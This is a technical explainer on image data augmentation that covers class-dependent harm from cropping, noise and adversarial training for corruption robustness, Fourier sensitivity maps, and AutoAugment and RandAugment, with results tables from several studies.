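Operations that are safe alone can make the label false when applied in sequence. Hendrycks and colleagues show that a chain of simple operations can take an image far from the original. They also report that applying AugMix on top of Mixup raised a network's error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%, possibly because manifold intrusion became more likely.

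### What random cropping does to individual classes

Random cropping is part of standard augmentation, so most baselines already include its failures. The usual ImageNet version picks a region covering between 8% and 100% of the image and enlarges it to the network's input size. Balestriero and colleagues varied the lower limit from 100%, which means almost no cropping, down to 8%. They trained 20 ResNet-50 models at each setting and averaged the results. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

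They then tested each class for harm, and could reject the hypothesis that cropping had improved accuracy for 4.5% of the classes at the 95% level and 2.6% at the 99% level. Chance alone could flag up to about 5% and 1% of classes at these levels, so the 99% result is more persuasive than the 95% result, and the losses of 22 points are more persuasive than either.

The harm carried over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted only a linear classifier on iNaturalist, a dataset with 10,000 plant and animal classes. Accuracy on one class was 70% without random cropping in the ImageNet training and 30% with it. An engineer who downloads a pretrained network may therefore inherit a weakness caused by augmentation they did not choose.

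False labels only partly explain the uneven accuracy across classes. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the network's parameters towards zero, alters no image, yet the same test flagged 30.3% of classes for it at the 95% level. Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, likewise argue that maximising average accuracy generally produces uneven accuracy across classes.

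### How much of the harm is real

Some of the reported losses arise because ImageNet's test labels give each photograph one class even when several would be correct. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) repeated the cropping experiment with ten ResNet-50 runs per setting and scored the predictions against both the original labels and a re-annotated set called ReaL. To create ReaL, people checked labels proposed by large models and could accept several for one picture.

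The 50 classes that lost the most accuracy under the original labels lost about 5 points on average by those labels, but 1 point by ReaL. Under ReaL, the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. Accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% in these runs under the original labels, but under ReaL it was highest with the strongest cropping. The 2022 figures therefore overstate the harm considerably, though some harm remains under ReaL.

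Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions that strong cropping made worse, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable.

| Type of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related objects | 53% | frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | academic gown and mortarboard |
| Practically identical classes | 16% | sunglass and sunglasses |
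| Unrelated objects | 10% | bath towel and pillow |

Confusing "sunglass" with "sunglasses" is hardly a mistake, since 87% of the pictures with one of these labels also fit the other. However, cropping caused the network to mistake a towel for a pillow, which is a real error.

Kirichenko and colleagues explain these errors with a car and a wheel. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, but training still labels it "car". Suppose that views of a lone wheel occur a times with the label "car" and b times with the label "wheel", and that p is the probability the network gives to "car". The cross-entropy on these views is

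$$-a\log p - b\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at p = a/(a + b). If a is 30 and b is 20, the best available answer to a lone wheel is "car", with 60% confidence. The class that loses accuracy is "wheel", yet the misleading images come from "car".

This explains why an earlier attempt to repair the damage failed. Balestriero and colleagues cropped only the classes that benefit from cropping, but the other classes still lost accuracy. They suspected that augmentation biases the whole network, even on classes that never receive it. Kirichenko and colleagues instead looked for classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car", and adjusted the cropping for those classes. For each one, they chose the lower limit that minimised the number of images of the class that the network missed plus the number of images of other classes that it wrongly assigned to the class. The next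 table gives the resulting accuracy in percent, measured against the original labels.

| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 8% for all | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |
| Down to 60% for all | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |
| No random cropping for harmed classes | 76.11 | 43.02 | 77.85 |
| Adjusted for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.68 | 56.34 | 77.75 |

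The adjusted policy achieves nearly half of gentler cropping's gain on the harmed classes and lowers overall accuracy by a tenth of a point. Removing random cropping from the harmed classes makes their accuracy much worse, probably because it removes correctly labelled close-ups (the b in the formula) and leaves the misleading ones. Kirichenko and colleagues selected the classes and the cropping limits using the same validation images on which they report accuracy, so the gain may be smaller on new photographs. Adjusting the policy for only ten classes improved a small vision transformer's accuracy on its harmed classes by about three points.

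RandAugment, which applies several random operations at the same magnitude, raised the same transformer's average accuracy by about half a point, but a minority of classes lost around 4 points. RandAugment and random colour changes often increased confusion between pairs of classes that differ in colour or texture, as expected if those cues define the class.

### Remedies proposed since

Jiang and colleagues change the weight of each class and leave the images unchanged. After each epoch, their method raises the weight of classes with low accuracy, within limits that keep it from ignoring the other classes. On six datasets, this made accuracy more even across classes with little effect on the average. Reweighting does not correct false labels, so it complements a careful choice of T but cannot replace it.

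Several recent methods protect the object that determines the label. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) cut the object out of each picture, fill the hole, and paste the object onto a background whose original object they have removed. They remove it because a second object could make the label ambiguous. They use six classifiers to choose among candidate cut-outs, preferring a foreground that supports the class and a background that does not. *Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets* (2026) also separates the region that defines the class from the rest, on the grounds that augmenting the whole image at one strength can distort the class or leave too little variety.

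*Ctrl-A* (Christensen, Bench and colleagues, 2026) adapts the strength of each operation separately during training, which could reduce the use of harmful ones. Christensen and colleagues report competitive results on datasets including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. But Balestriero and colleagues warn that a policy learned to maximise average performance may sacrifice performance on a few classes, so automatic tuning still needs per-class checks.

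All of this assumes that the original labels are right. If one is wrong, every altered version of the image inherits the error. Zheng and Teng (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* that augmentation can then amplify uncertainty and make the model generalise less well. Label cleaning should therefore come before augmentation.

### Checking an operation before using it

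In a hypothetical recycling plant, a camera above a conveyor belt sorts items into clear glass, green glass, brown glass and cans. The engineer is considering a hue shift, which moves every colour by a random angle around the colour wheel, up to 60 degrees in either direction.

The first step is to list the expected test conditions. At the plant, these are ageing lamps that tint the picture, dust on the lens, and blur from the moving belt. A hue shift imitates the tint, so it is relevant here. An operation that imitates none of these conditions may still help by adding variety, but its use has to be justified in the later steps.

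**Step 2 is to list the cues that define each class.** Shape separates cans from bottles, and colour separates the three kinds of glass. The hue shift could therefore make the labels for green and brown glass wrong, but it barely affects clear glass and bare metal because they have little colour.

**3. Viewing samples at the highest magnitude.** The engineer prints a few dozen altered images per class at the full 60-degree hue shift, because a random draw would mostly show milder shifts. Many of the brown bottles now look green and some green ones look brown, so the engineer adds a 15-degree limit as a second candidate.

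**4. People should relabel a sample.** They should not see the original labels, and they need a "cannot tell" option. The sample should include unaltered images, since people also disagree about those. Here they label 100 images per class at each setting. If none of 100 labels changes, the true rate of label changes could still be as high as 3%.

**5. Compare accuracy per class, with and without the operation.** The engineer trains three networks that differ only in the hue shift and tests them on 500 validation images per class. The table shows the percentage of images that people still assign to the original class, then each network's accuracy.

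| Class | People: unaltered | People: 15° | People: 60° | Network: no shift | Network: up to 15° | Network: up to 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear glass | 99 | 99 | 98 | 90 | 93 | 95 |
| Green glass | 98 | 97 | 66 | 93 | 94 | 91 |
| Brown glass | 98 | 96 | 58 | 92 | 92 | 86 |
| Can | 100 | 100 | 99 | 89 | 93 | 96 |
| Average | 98.8 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 91 | 93 | 92 |

The 60-degree shift raises average accuracy by one point, but it lowers accuracy on brown glass by six points, about three times the standard error of the difference (two points). The two-point loss on green glass could be chance. Such comparisons quickly become unreliable with fewer images. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a class accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 7 points. Averaging over repeated training runs reduces the variation from training, but not the variation from which 50 images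 were chosen.

The engineer should also check which wrong classes the network predicted, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend. Of the 500 brown bottles, the network trained without the shift classified 18 as green, and the one trained with the 60-degree shift classified 50 as green. The shift makes some green bottles in the training set look brown while they keep the label "green". Turning off the shift for brown glass alone would leave these misleading images in the training set.

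The same comparison can rank several operations. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (2025) calls an operation effective if performance with it is above the standard-error range of a baseline without augmentation, ineffective if it is within that range, and harmful if it is below. Performance was best with only the most effective operations and declined gradually as the researchers added the others.

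The 15-degree limit is the better choice for the plant because it has the highest average accuracy, no class loses accuracy, and people's labels hardly change. Before adopting it, the engineer should repeat the fifth step on tinted images, because the table only covers clean images and the shift was meant to help with the lamps.

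## Training on noise, random and worst-case

Adding random noise to a training image rarely makes its label false, because shapes and average colours survive unless the noise is very strong. However, the first studies suggested that a network trained on noise does not also improve on blur, fog or compression. These studies included the blur experiments mentioned earlier, which Vasiljevic and colleagues ran in 2016, and a 2018 study of 12 types of distortion by Geirhos and colleagues. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) summarise the 2018 study in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, writing that training on one type of distortion did not tend to improve accuracy on the others.

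*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion. Training ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise of a carefully chosen strength raised its accuracy on the 12 non-noise ImageNet-C corruptions from 42.3% to 47.1%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, to 75.9%. Differences in the strength of the training noise and the number of clean images kept in training explain much of the disagreement.

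### Adding Gaussian noise step by step

The method treats pixel values as numbers between 0 and 1. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It leaves half of the images unchanged.
2. For every colour value of every pixel in the other half, it draws an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and adds it.
3. It sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1, which is known as clipping.
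4. It trains on the whole batch with the original labels.

In the notation used earlier, this minimises

$$R_{\text{noise}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\tfrac12\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,\ell\big(f(\mathrm{clip}(x_i+\delta)),y_i\big)\Big].$$

Rusak and colleagues took a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and trained it for another 30 to 90 epochs at a low learning rate. Starting from random parameters gave worse results.

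The main setting is σ, and the best value for ResNet-50 was about 0.5, which is strong enough to make a mid-grey colour value of 0.5 fully dark or fully bright about a third of the time. The five severities of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C are all weaker, with σ from 0.08 to 0.38. Drawing σ at random from those five values during training gave higher accuracy on the three noise types (about 65%, against 58% with σ fixed at 0.5) but lower accuracy on the other 12 corruption types (45.2% against 47.1%).

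Training on noise improves accuracy on some other corruptions but not all. With σ at 0.5, accuracy rose from 27% to 38% under glass blur, from 45% to 55% on pixelated images and from 53% to 62% under JPEG compression. It stayed the same when brightness or contrast was altered, and fell from 46% to 44% under fog.

To avoid training on a test corruption, Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on speckle noise, a development corruption in which the noise grows with pixel brightness. This network reached 46.4% on the full benchmark, compared with 39.2% for standard training. Speckle is still similar to the three noise types in the test, so the scores that exclude those types are better evidence of transfer.

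### Why earlier studies found less

Rusak and colleagues point out that their noise was far weaker than that of Geirhos and colleagues. They also compare their method with a 2019 experiment by Ford and colleagues, who had reported only a small gain. Ford and colleagues trained InceptionV3, another convolutional network, from random parameters and added noise to every image, with σ drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.4. Rusak and colleagues used a pretrained InceptionV3, fixed σ at 0.4 and kept half of each batch clean.

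| InceptionV3 | Clean accuracy (%) | All 15 corruptions | Three noise types | Other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, standard | 75.9 | 38.8 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Ford, with noise | 74.2 | 42.7 | 38.9 | 43.4 |
| Rusak, standard | 77.2 | 41.6 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Rusak, with noise | 78.1 | 49.5 | 59.9 | 46.9 |

The last two columns are averages of the published accuracies for each corruption. On the 12 corruptions that are not noise, the two methods gained similar amounts, 4.0 and 4.9 points. Nearly all of the difference between them comes from the noise types, where they gained about 4 and 20 points. The 2019 experiment had therefore already shown some transfer, and it is puzzling that the network's accuracy on noise improved so little. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot identify the cause.

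Kireev and colleagues tested one candidate, the share of clean images, by training a randomly initialized ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table's column for the 12 other corruptions again shows an average of their published figures.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | All 15 corruptions | Other 12 | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 88.5 |
| Noise in every image | 92.5 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
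| Noise in half of the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.9 | 78.7 |

When every training image contained noise, the whole improvement came from the noise corruptions, and accuracy on the other 12 corruptions fell slightly. When half of the images contained noise, accuracy on those 12 rose by almost four points. These results come close to reproducing both sides of the dispute in one experiment, although the best σ also differed between the two runs (0.05 and 0.1).

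Kireev and colleagues call the problem σ-overfitting, and its cause is geometric. An image with d colour values is a point in d-dimensional space, and Gaussian noise moves it by a distance of

$$\|\delta\|_2\approx\sigma\sqrt{d},$$

with very little variation when d is large. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so with σ at 0.05 every noisy copy lies about 2.8 units from its original. A network that trains only on such copies never sees a clean image or a slightly noisy one. When Kireev and colleagues tested this network on 1,000 images at different noise levels, its loss was lowest near the training level and higher for both weaker and stronger noise.

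Keeping half of each batch clean reduces σ-overfitting but doesn't always remove it. On ImageNet-100, which consists of every tenth ImageNet class, the loss of the network trained with half-clean batches was still about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at 0.45. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 55.2%, compared with 47.5% for standard training and 46.7% with noise in every image. Clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.8%, a much larger drop than Rusak and colleagues had on the full ImageNet. They started from a pretrained network, which may explain the difference, but the networks and datasets also differ.

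Both groups chose σ by its score on the test corruptions, so their figures are likely to be a little optimistic for someone who has to choose σ without access to those corruptions.

### Noise in a random square

Patch Gaussian, the method of Lopes and colleagues, keeps clean detail in the training data by confining the noise to its random square:

$$\tilde{x}=\mathrm{clip}(x+M\odot\delta),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

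where the mask M is 1 inside the square and 0 outside. If the square covers the whole picture, this is ordinary noise training. If σ is very large, nothing inside the square is recognisable and the effect resembles Cutout. Between these extremes, the network sees noisy and intact regions in the same image. Lopes and colleagues hoped in this way to avoid the loss of clean accuracy that noise over the whole image can cause.

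They largely succeeded, since ResNet-50's clean accuracy was 76.0%, against 76.4% for their own baseline. The gain under corruption was modest. Rusak and colleagues quote accuracies of 43.6% on all of ImageNet-C and 43.7% without the noise types, well below the 49.4% and 47.1% they achieved with their own method. For a pretrained ResNet-50, leaving half of the images clean thus protected clean accuracy at least as well as leaving part of each image clean, and made the network more robust.

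The network trained with noise in square patches (Patch Gaussian) reached 54% in fog, while the network trained with noise over the whole image reached 44%. Differences in training code could account for this entire advantage. The standard InceptionV3 networks of Ford and Rusak also differ by ten points in fog (52.4% and 42.2%), and neither was trained on noise.

### Noise from several norms

Gaussian noise changes nearly every pixel by a moderate amount. Other noise changes a few pixels drastically, or all of them within a strict limit. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, cover this range by drawing noise of a limited size ε under different norms,

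$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{d}|\delta_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon.$$

The noise is similar to Gaussian noise for p = 2 and has a few large changes among many small ones for p = 0.5. The cases p = 0 and p = ∞ are defined separately. With p = 0, the program sets a fixed share of the colour values to 0 or 1, much like impulse noise. With p = ∞, it changes every value by a random amount between −ε and ε.

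For the values of p in between, the program first draws a positive random number for each colour value, from a gamma distribution with shape 1/p, and takes its p-th root. It gives each result a random sign, which yields a vector a, and then rescales the vector:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,w^{1/d}\,\frac{a}{\|a\|_p},$$

where w is a random number between 0 and 1. The factor with w is supposed to spread the samples through the inside of the permitted region. In 3,072 dimensions it barely does so, because even w = 0.1 gives a factor of 0.999. Each choice of ε therefore amounts to a single noise strength, and a network that trains on only one ε is exposed to σ-overfitting.

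This makes mixtures attractive. The 2023 study compared single norms with random mixtures on three convolutional networks. In the next table, the "three-norm mixture" draws p from 0, 2 and ∞ at ten strengths each, and the "mild mixture" draws from nine norms at the five weakest strengths. The table shows the change in error from standard training in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements. The average covers 19 corruptions, four of which are noise.

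| Dataset | Training noise | Clean images | All 19 corruptions | Without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | p = 0.5 | +1.1 | −6.2 | −1.7 |
| | p = 2 | +1.1 | −3.7 | −1.2 |
| | p = ∞ | +1.5 | −2.7 | −0.3 |
| | Three-norm mixture | +1.8 | −13.0 | −4.8 |
| | Mild mixture | +1.1 | −10.8 | −3.5 |
| TinyImageNet | p = 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| | p = 2 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
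| | Three-norm mixture | +0.4 | −2.8 | −0.7 |
| | Mild mixture | −0.1 | −2.7 | −0.8 |

On the CIFAR sets, training on noise from a mixture of norms helped about two to four times as much as training on noise from a single norm. On TinyImageNet, single norms gave no useful improvement, and even the mixtures improved results on non-noise corruptions by less than a point. The number of norms in the mixture seems to matter little. Siedel and colleagues found that noise from most norms covers overlapping regions of image space, so training on one also helps with the others. The exception is p = 0. Training on it helps little with the other norms, and training on them helps little with it, so a mixture should include it.

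In the same experiments, noise so faint that people can hardly see it raised the error of a standard DenseNet on CIFAR-100 by 12% relative to its error on clean images. Training on the three-norm mixture cut this increase to about 1%.

Noise helps less when training already includes strong image operations. With TrivialAugment on CIFAR-100, adding the three-norm mixture lowered DenseNet's average error from 37.9% to 35.3%, but it raised error on the non-noise types from 33.3% to 37.4% and clean error by more than two points.

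### How to make a Fourier sensitivity map

Training on noise tends to improve accuracy on images degraded by blur, pixelation and compression, but it tends to have little effect on accuracy under fog and contrast changes, or to reduce it. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this pattern through spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns that differ in width, direction and strength, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength of each. Broad stripes are low frequencies and carry gradual changes in brightness, while narrow stripes are high frequencies and carry edges and fine texture.

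Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so it has a larger share of high-frequency energy than a photograph does. Blur mainly removes or alters fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low frequencies.

A Fourier sensitivity map shows which frequencies a particular network depends on. To make one, the researcher picks a frequency with coordinates (i, j) and constructs the striped pattern U for that frequency, scaled to a length of 1. The researcher then adds the pattern to many test images X,

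$$\tilde{X}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where v sets the strength and r is +1 or −1 at random, chosen separately for each colour channel. The network's error on these images gives the colour of one cell of the map. Repeating this for every frequency fills the map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre. Yin and colleagues used v = 4 with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and v = 15.7 with the whole ImageNet validation set.

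The map of a standard CIFAR-10 network shows high error almost everywhere except in a small area at the centre. Gaussian noise training and adversarial training each reduce error sharply at the higher frequencies but shrink the low-error area at the centre. A separate test with filtered noise agrees with the maps: when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

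### Why noise training can hurt in fog

Both kinds of training make fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to depend more on broad patterns of light, which fog and low contrast disturb. Yin and colleagues tested this explanation with a network whose input images have their high frequencies filtered out. If reliance on low frequencies causes the trade-off, this network should show it too, even though it never trained on noise. The table gives accuracy in percent for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10-C.

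| Network | Clean images | Shot noise | Pixelate | Fog | Contrast | Average over corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3 | 67.7 | 73.2 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise training | 93.7 | 92.3 | 89.8 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 82.9 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| High frequencies removed | 92.4 | 74.5 | 91.6 | 81.9 | 69.2 | 83.0 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 78.3 | 70.7 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 86.1 |

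As predicted, the filtered network does better on noise and pixelation and worse on fog and contrast. But it does much worse than the noise-trained network on shot noise, so networks must learn more from noise training than to ignore fine detail.

The measured benefit of noise training depends on the score. Average accuracy rose by almost six points, but when Yin and colleagues divided each error by the standard network's, the mean ratio fell only from 100% to 98%. Error in fog had nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%, and that large ratio offset much of the gain on noise.

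The size of the loss depends on the training recipe. Yin and colleagues added noise to every training image, and ResNet-50 lost about ten points of accuracy in fog and nine in contrast on ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues started from a pretrained network and left half of each batch clean, and the losses were two points in fog and none in contrast. The comparison is rough because the test images differ in compression, but Kireev and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10 that leaving half of each batch clean reduced the loss in fog, from 17 points to 10.

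Frequency is a poor guide for choosing an augmentation against fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but worse on fog itself, where its accuracy at the highest severity fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They tentatively suggest that a network can fairly easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which contain most of the picture. The noise also matches the strength of each wave in fog but not how the waves line up to form a cloud, so a network may treat the noise and the fog as different things.

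More varied training avoids much of the trade-off. AutoAugment, without its brightness and contrast operations, improved accuracy on both fog and contrast in the table, although it was slightly worse than standard training on pixelated images. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all the corruptions except one and tested them on the one left out. Across the 13 types they could test this way, accuracy averaged about 92%, compared with 76% for standard training. The test is generous, because defocus blur stays in the training set when Gaussian blur is left out, and the training and test severities were the same. But no other corruption in the set is that similar to contrast, and accuracy on contrast still rose from 82% to 90%.

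In 2024, Vaish and colleagues used the wave patterns for training by adding Fourier basis functions to the training images. A single wave concentrates its energy in one frequency, whereas Gaussian noise spreads it over all of them, so choosing the waves gives direct control over which frequencies the network learns to withstand. The fog-noise result is a reason to test such a method on real corruptions as well as on the sensitivity map.

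### The min-max objective

Random noise is an inefficient teacher in one respect, since most random draws hardly affect the prediction. Worst-case training searches for a harmful change and trains on that. If θ stands for the network's parameters and Δ for the set of permitted changes, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

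The inner maximization finds the change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the network to reduce that loss. This objective replaces the average over random transformations in ordinary augmentation with a maximum. The set Δ must be small enough that every label stays correct, because the search will find any change in it that turns one class into another.

The methods below differ in what they search over. Adversarial training searches for a separate δ for each image, and adversarial noise training searches for a distribution of noise. AugMax searches over mixtures of image operations, and AdA searches over the parameters of image-to-image networks.

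### Adversarial noise training

In adversarial noise training (ANT), which Rusak and colleagues introduced, a small second network learns what kind of noise hurts the classifier most. This generator takes ordinary Gaussian noise as input and reshapes it. In the basic version it processes each pixel separately, so the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at the next, and the generator can only change the distribution of values. With φ for the generator's parameters, the objective becomes

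$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon.$$

The program rescales every noise sample to the same length ε, because otherwise the generator could increase the classifier's error just by making the noise stronger. Rusak and colleagues set ε to 135, the average length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping.

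Training alternates between updating the generator and updating the classifier. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% receives noise from the current generator, and 20% receives noise from earlier versions of it so that the classifier stays robust to that noise too. Three times per epoch, training of the generator restarts from scratch, which prevents the search from getting stuck on one kind of noise.

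The learned noise is much more damaging than Gaussian noise. For a standard ResNet-50, the median length of the noise vector needed to cause a mistake was 39 for Gaussian noise and 16 for learned noise. After ANT, these lengths rose to 137 and 95. Ordinary training with Gaussian noise raised them only to 75 and 32.

The gain on ImageNet-C is smaller. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in percent. The "local patterns" version lets the generator relate neighbouring pixels within a 3 × 3 square, to try to imitate snow or rain.

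| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | Without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| ANT | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| ANT without earlier generators | 75.7 | 48.9 | 46.5 |
| ANT with local patterns | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |

On corruptions other than noise, ANT is only 0.6 points better than well-tuned Gaussian noise, and the version of ANT with local patterns is no better than Gaussian noise. That version reaches 39% on snow, against 36% for basic ANT and 35% for Gaussian noise, but loses a few points on blur. On a corrupted version of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, ANT and Gaussian noise both reach 92.4%. For most purposes, the extra accuracy hardly justifies training a second network. AugMix is more accurate than either method on clean images and on non-noise corruptions.

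Rusak and colleagues argue that noise with local patterns differs enough from the test noise for a fair evaluation on the full benchmark. Kireev and colleagues partly disagree because the generator's direct connection from input to output lets some Gaussian noise straight through. This dispute does not affect the results in the last column.

### Adversarial training with small perturbations

Standard adversarial training looks for the worst δ for each image within a small distance ε. The program takes a step up the gradient of the loss, pulls the result back if it has moved further than ε, and repeats this several times. When ε is small, one full-length step works about as well:

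$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_{x}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big).$$

Adversarial training had a reputation for handling common corruptions poorly. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that another group had trained adversarially and found 29.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, ten points below standard training. Accuracy on fog fell from 45.8% to 5.8%.

Kireev and colleagues showed that much of the trouble came from the size of ε, which earlier researchers had chosen for defence against deliberate attacks. Researchers studying attacks on CIFAR-10 commonly let each colour value change by up to 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained with that limit reached 73.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, slightly below standard training. With a limit of 1/255, it reached 82.7%. Limiting the overall length of δ instead of each value raised accuracy slightly further, to 83.4% at ε = 0.1. The next table shows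 accuracy in percent for several values of this second limit.

| ε in training | All 15 corruptions | Impulse noise | JPEG | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 74.6 | 51.5 | 79.3 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| 0.05 | 81.9 | 66.4 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 65.9 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 75.1 | 90.2 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 79.4 | 79.7 | 86.7 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 73.7 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 54.1 | 44.0 |

The best ε depends on the corruption. A value near 0.5 works best for impulse noise, while accuracy on fog and contrast falls with each increase in ε, as the frequency explanation predicts. Kireev and colleagues first chose ε using the test corruptions, but when they chose it again using the four development corruptions, they got the same value for this version of the method.

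Adversarial training with ε = 0.1 helps even though most corruptions in CIFAR-10-C move an image at least ten times as far. Kireev and colleagues suggest that pushing the nearest misclassified image further away also pushes away misclassified images in ordinary directions. Adversarial training also avoids σ-overfitting, so it needs no clean images in the batch.

The advantage they report for adversarial training over simple Gaussian augmentation holds only when the noise is added to every training image. A network trained with noise in half of the images scored 85.0% on the full benchmark. Without the three noise corruptions, on which training with noise has an advantage, it scored 83.9%, against 83.8% for adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images was also similar, at 93.2% with noise and 93.6% with adversarial training. Adversarial training took 1.3 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with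 0.8 for standard training, while drawing random noise takes almost no time.

An engineer who expects fog may prefer AdvProp, an earlier method that trains on both clean and adversarial images but normalises the network's internal signals separately for each kind. At test time the network uses only the normalisation settings for clean images. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, AdvProp's accuracy in fog was 88.2%, almost the same as with standard training. Its accuracy was 94.7% on clean images and 82.9% over all corruptions. On the contrast corruption, it was still about eight points less accurate than standard training.

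Kireev and colleagues also developed a version of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal signals as well as the pixels. It reached 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 93.1% on clean images. On the larger photographs of ImageNet-100, the gains from worst-case training nearly disappeared. Standard training reached 47.5% on corrupted images, adversarial training 48.4%, and the version with internal perturbations 48.8%. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged, and training took about one and a half times as long.

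## Randomly combining simple image operations

AutoAugment was the first of a family of methods that randomly combine operations from a small set, such as rotating, shearing and posterizing. It handled fog and low contrast better than noise training did, but its search for the best operations took thousands of GPU hours. Later methods replaced most of that search with random draws and lost little or no accuracy on clean images.

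### AutoAugment

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, treated the choice of T as a search problem with 16 operations. Their basic unit, a sub-policy, is a pair of operations in a fixed order, each with its own probability and magnitude. One sub-policy for photographs of house numbers shears the image sideways with probability 0.9 at magnitude 7 out of 10, then inverts the colours with probability 0.8. Five sub-policies make a policy, and the program picks one of the five at random for each training image. With 10 possible magnitudes and 11 possible probabilities, the number of policies is

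$$(16\times 10\times 11)^{10}\approx 2.9\times 10^{32}.$$

A small recurrent network, the controller, generates a policy. A second network trains with that policy for 120 epochs, and its accuracy on held-out images is the reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the controller to generate high-scoring policies more often. After about 15,000 policies, the search merges the best five into a final policy with 25 sub-policies.

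To save time, Cubuk and colleagues searched for policies using only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and 6,000 ImageNet images from 120 classes. The searches still took about 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet. The ImageNet policy raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%.

With AutoAugment, the clean error of a large WideResNet on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.9% to 2.6%, but those runs also used Cutout, which reaches 3.1% without any search. When Cubuk and colleagues replaced the learned policy with randomly drawn ones, the error also averaged 3.1%, which they describe as a clear improvement over the baseline. If those runs also included Cutout, as the main ones did, the random policies did not improve on Cutout alone, and the remaining half a percentage point came from the search.

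### RandAugment and TrivialAugment

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduces the choice of augmentations to two numbers, N and M. For each image, the program picks N operations from a list of 14 with equal probability and applies them in sequence, all at the same magnitude M. The engineer tries a few values of N and M directly on the actual task, without a separate search on a smaller proxy task.

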